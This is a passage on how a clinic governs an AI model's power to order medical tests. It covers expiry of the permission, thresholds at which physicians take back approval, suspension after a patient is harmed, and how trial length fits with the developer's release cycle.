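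The permission expires after a year or when the underlying model changes, whichever comes first. If more than 10% of tests in any month are unnecessary, physicians resume approving each order. If a patient is seriously harmed after the assistant misses a warning sign, the clinic suspends the assistant's power to order tests, has physicians resume checking every history closely, and alerts the company so that it can check other clinics.

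If the clinic sees 500 of these patients a month, the trial of 1,000 takes two months, and the earlier tests and the approval stage take longer. A developer that releases a model every four months could release another before the clinic finishes. The clinic can skip some versions only if the developer keeps the old one available, so the clinic should get that commitment in its contract before giving the assistant any power to order tests.
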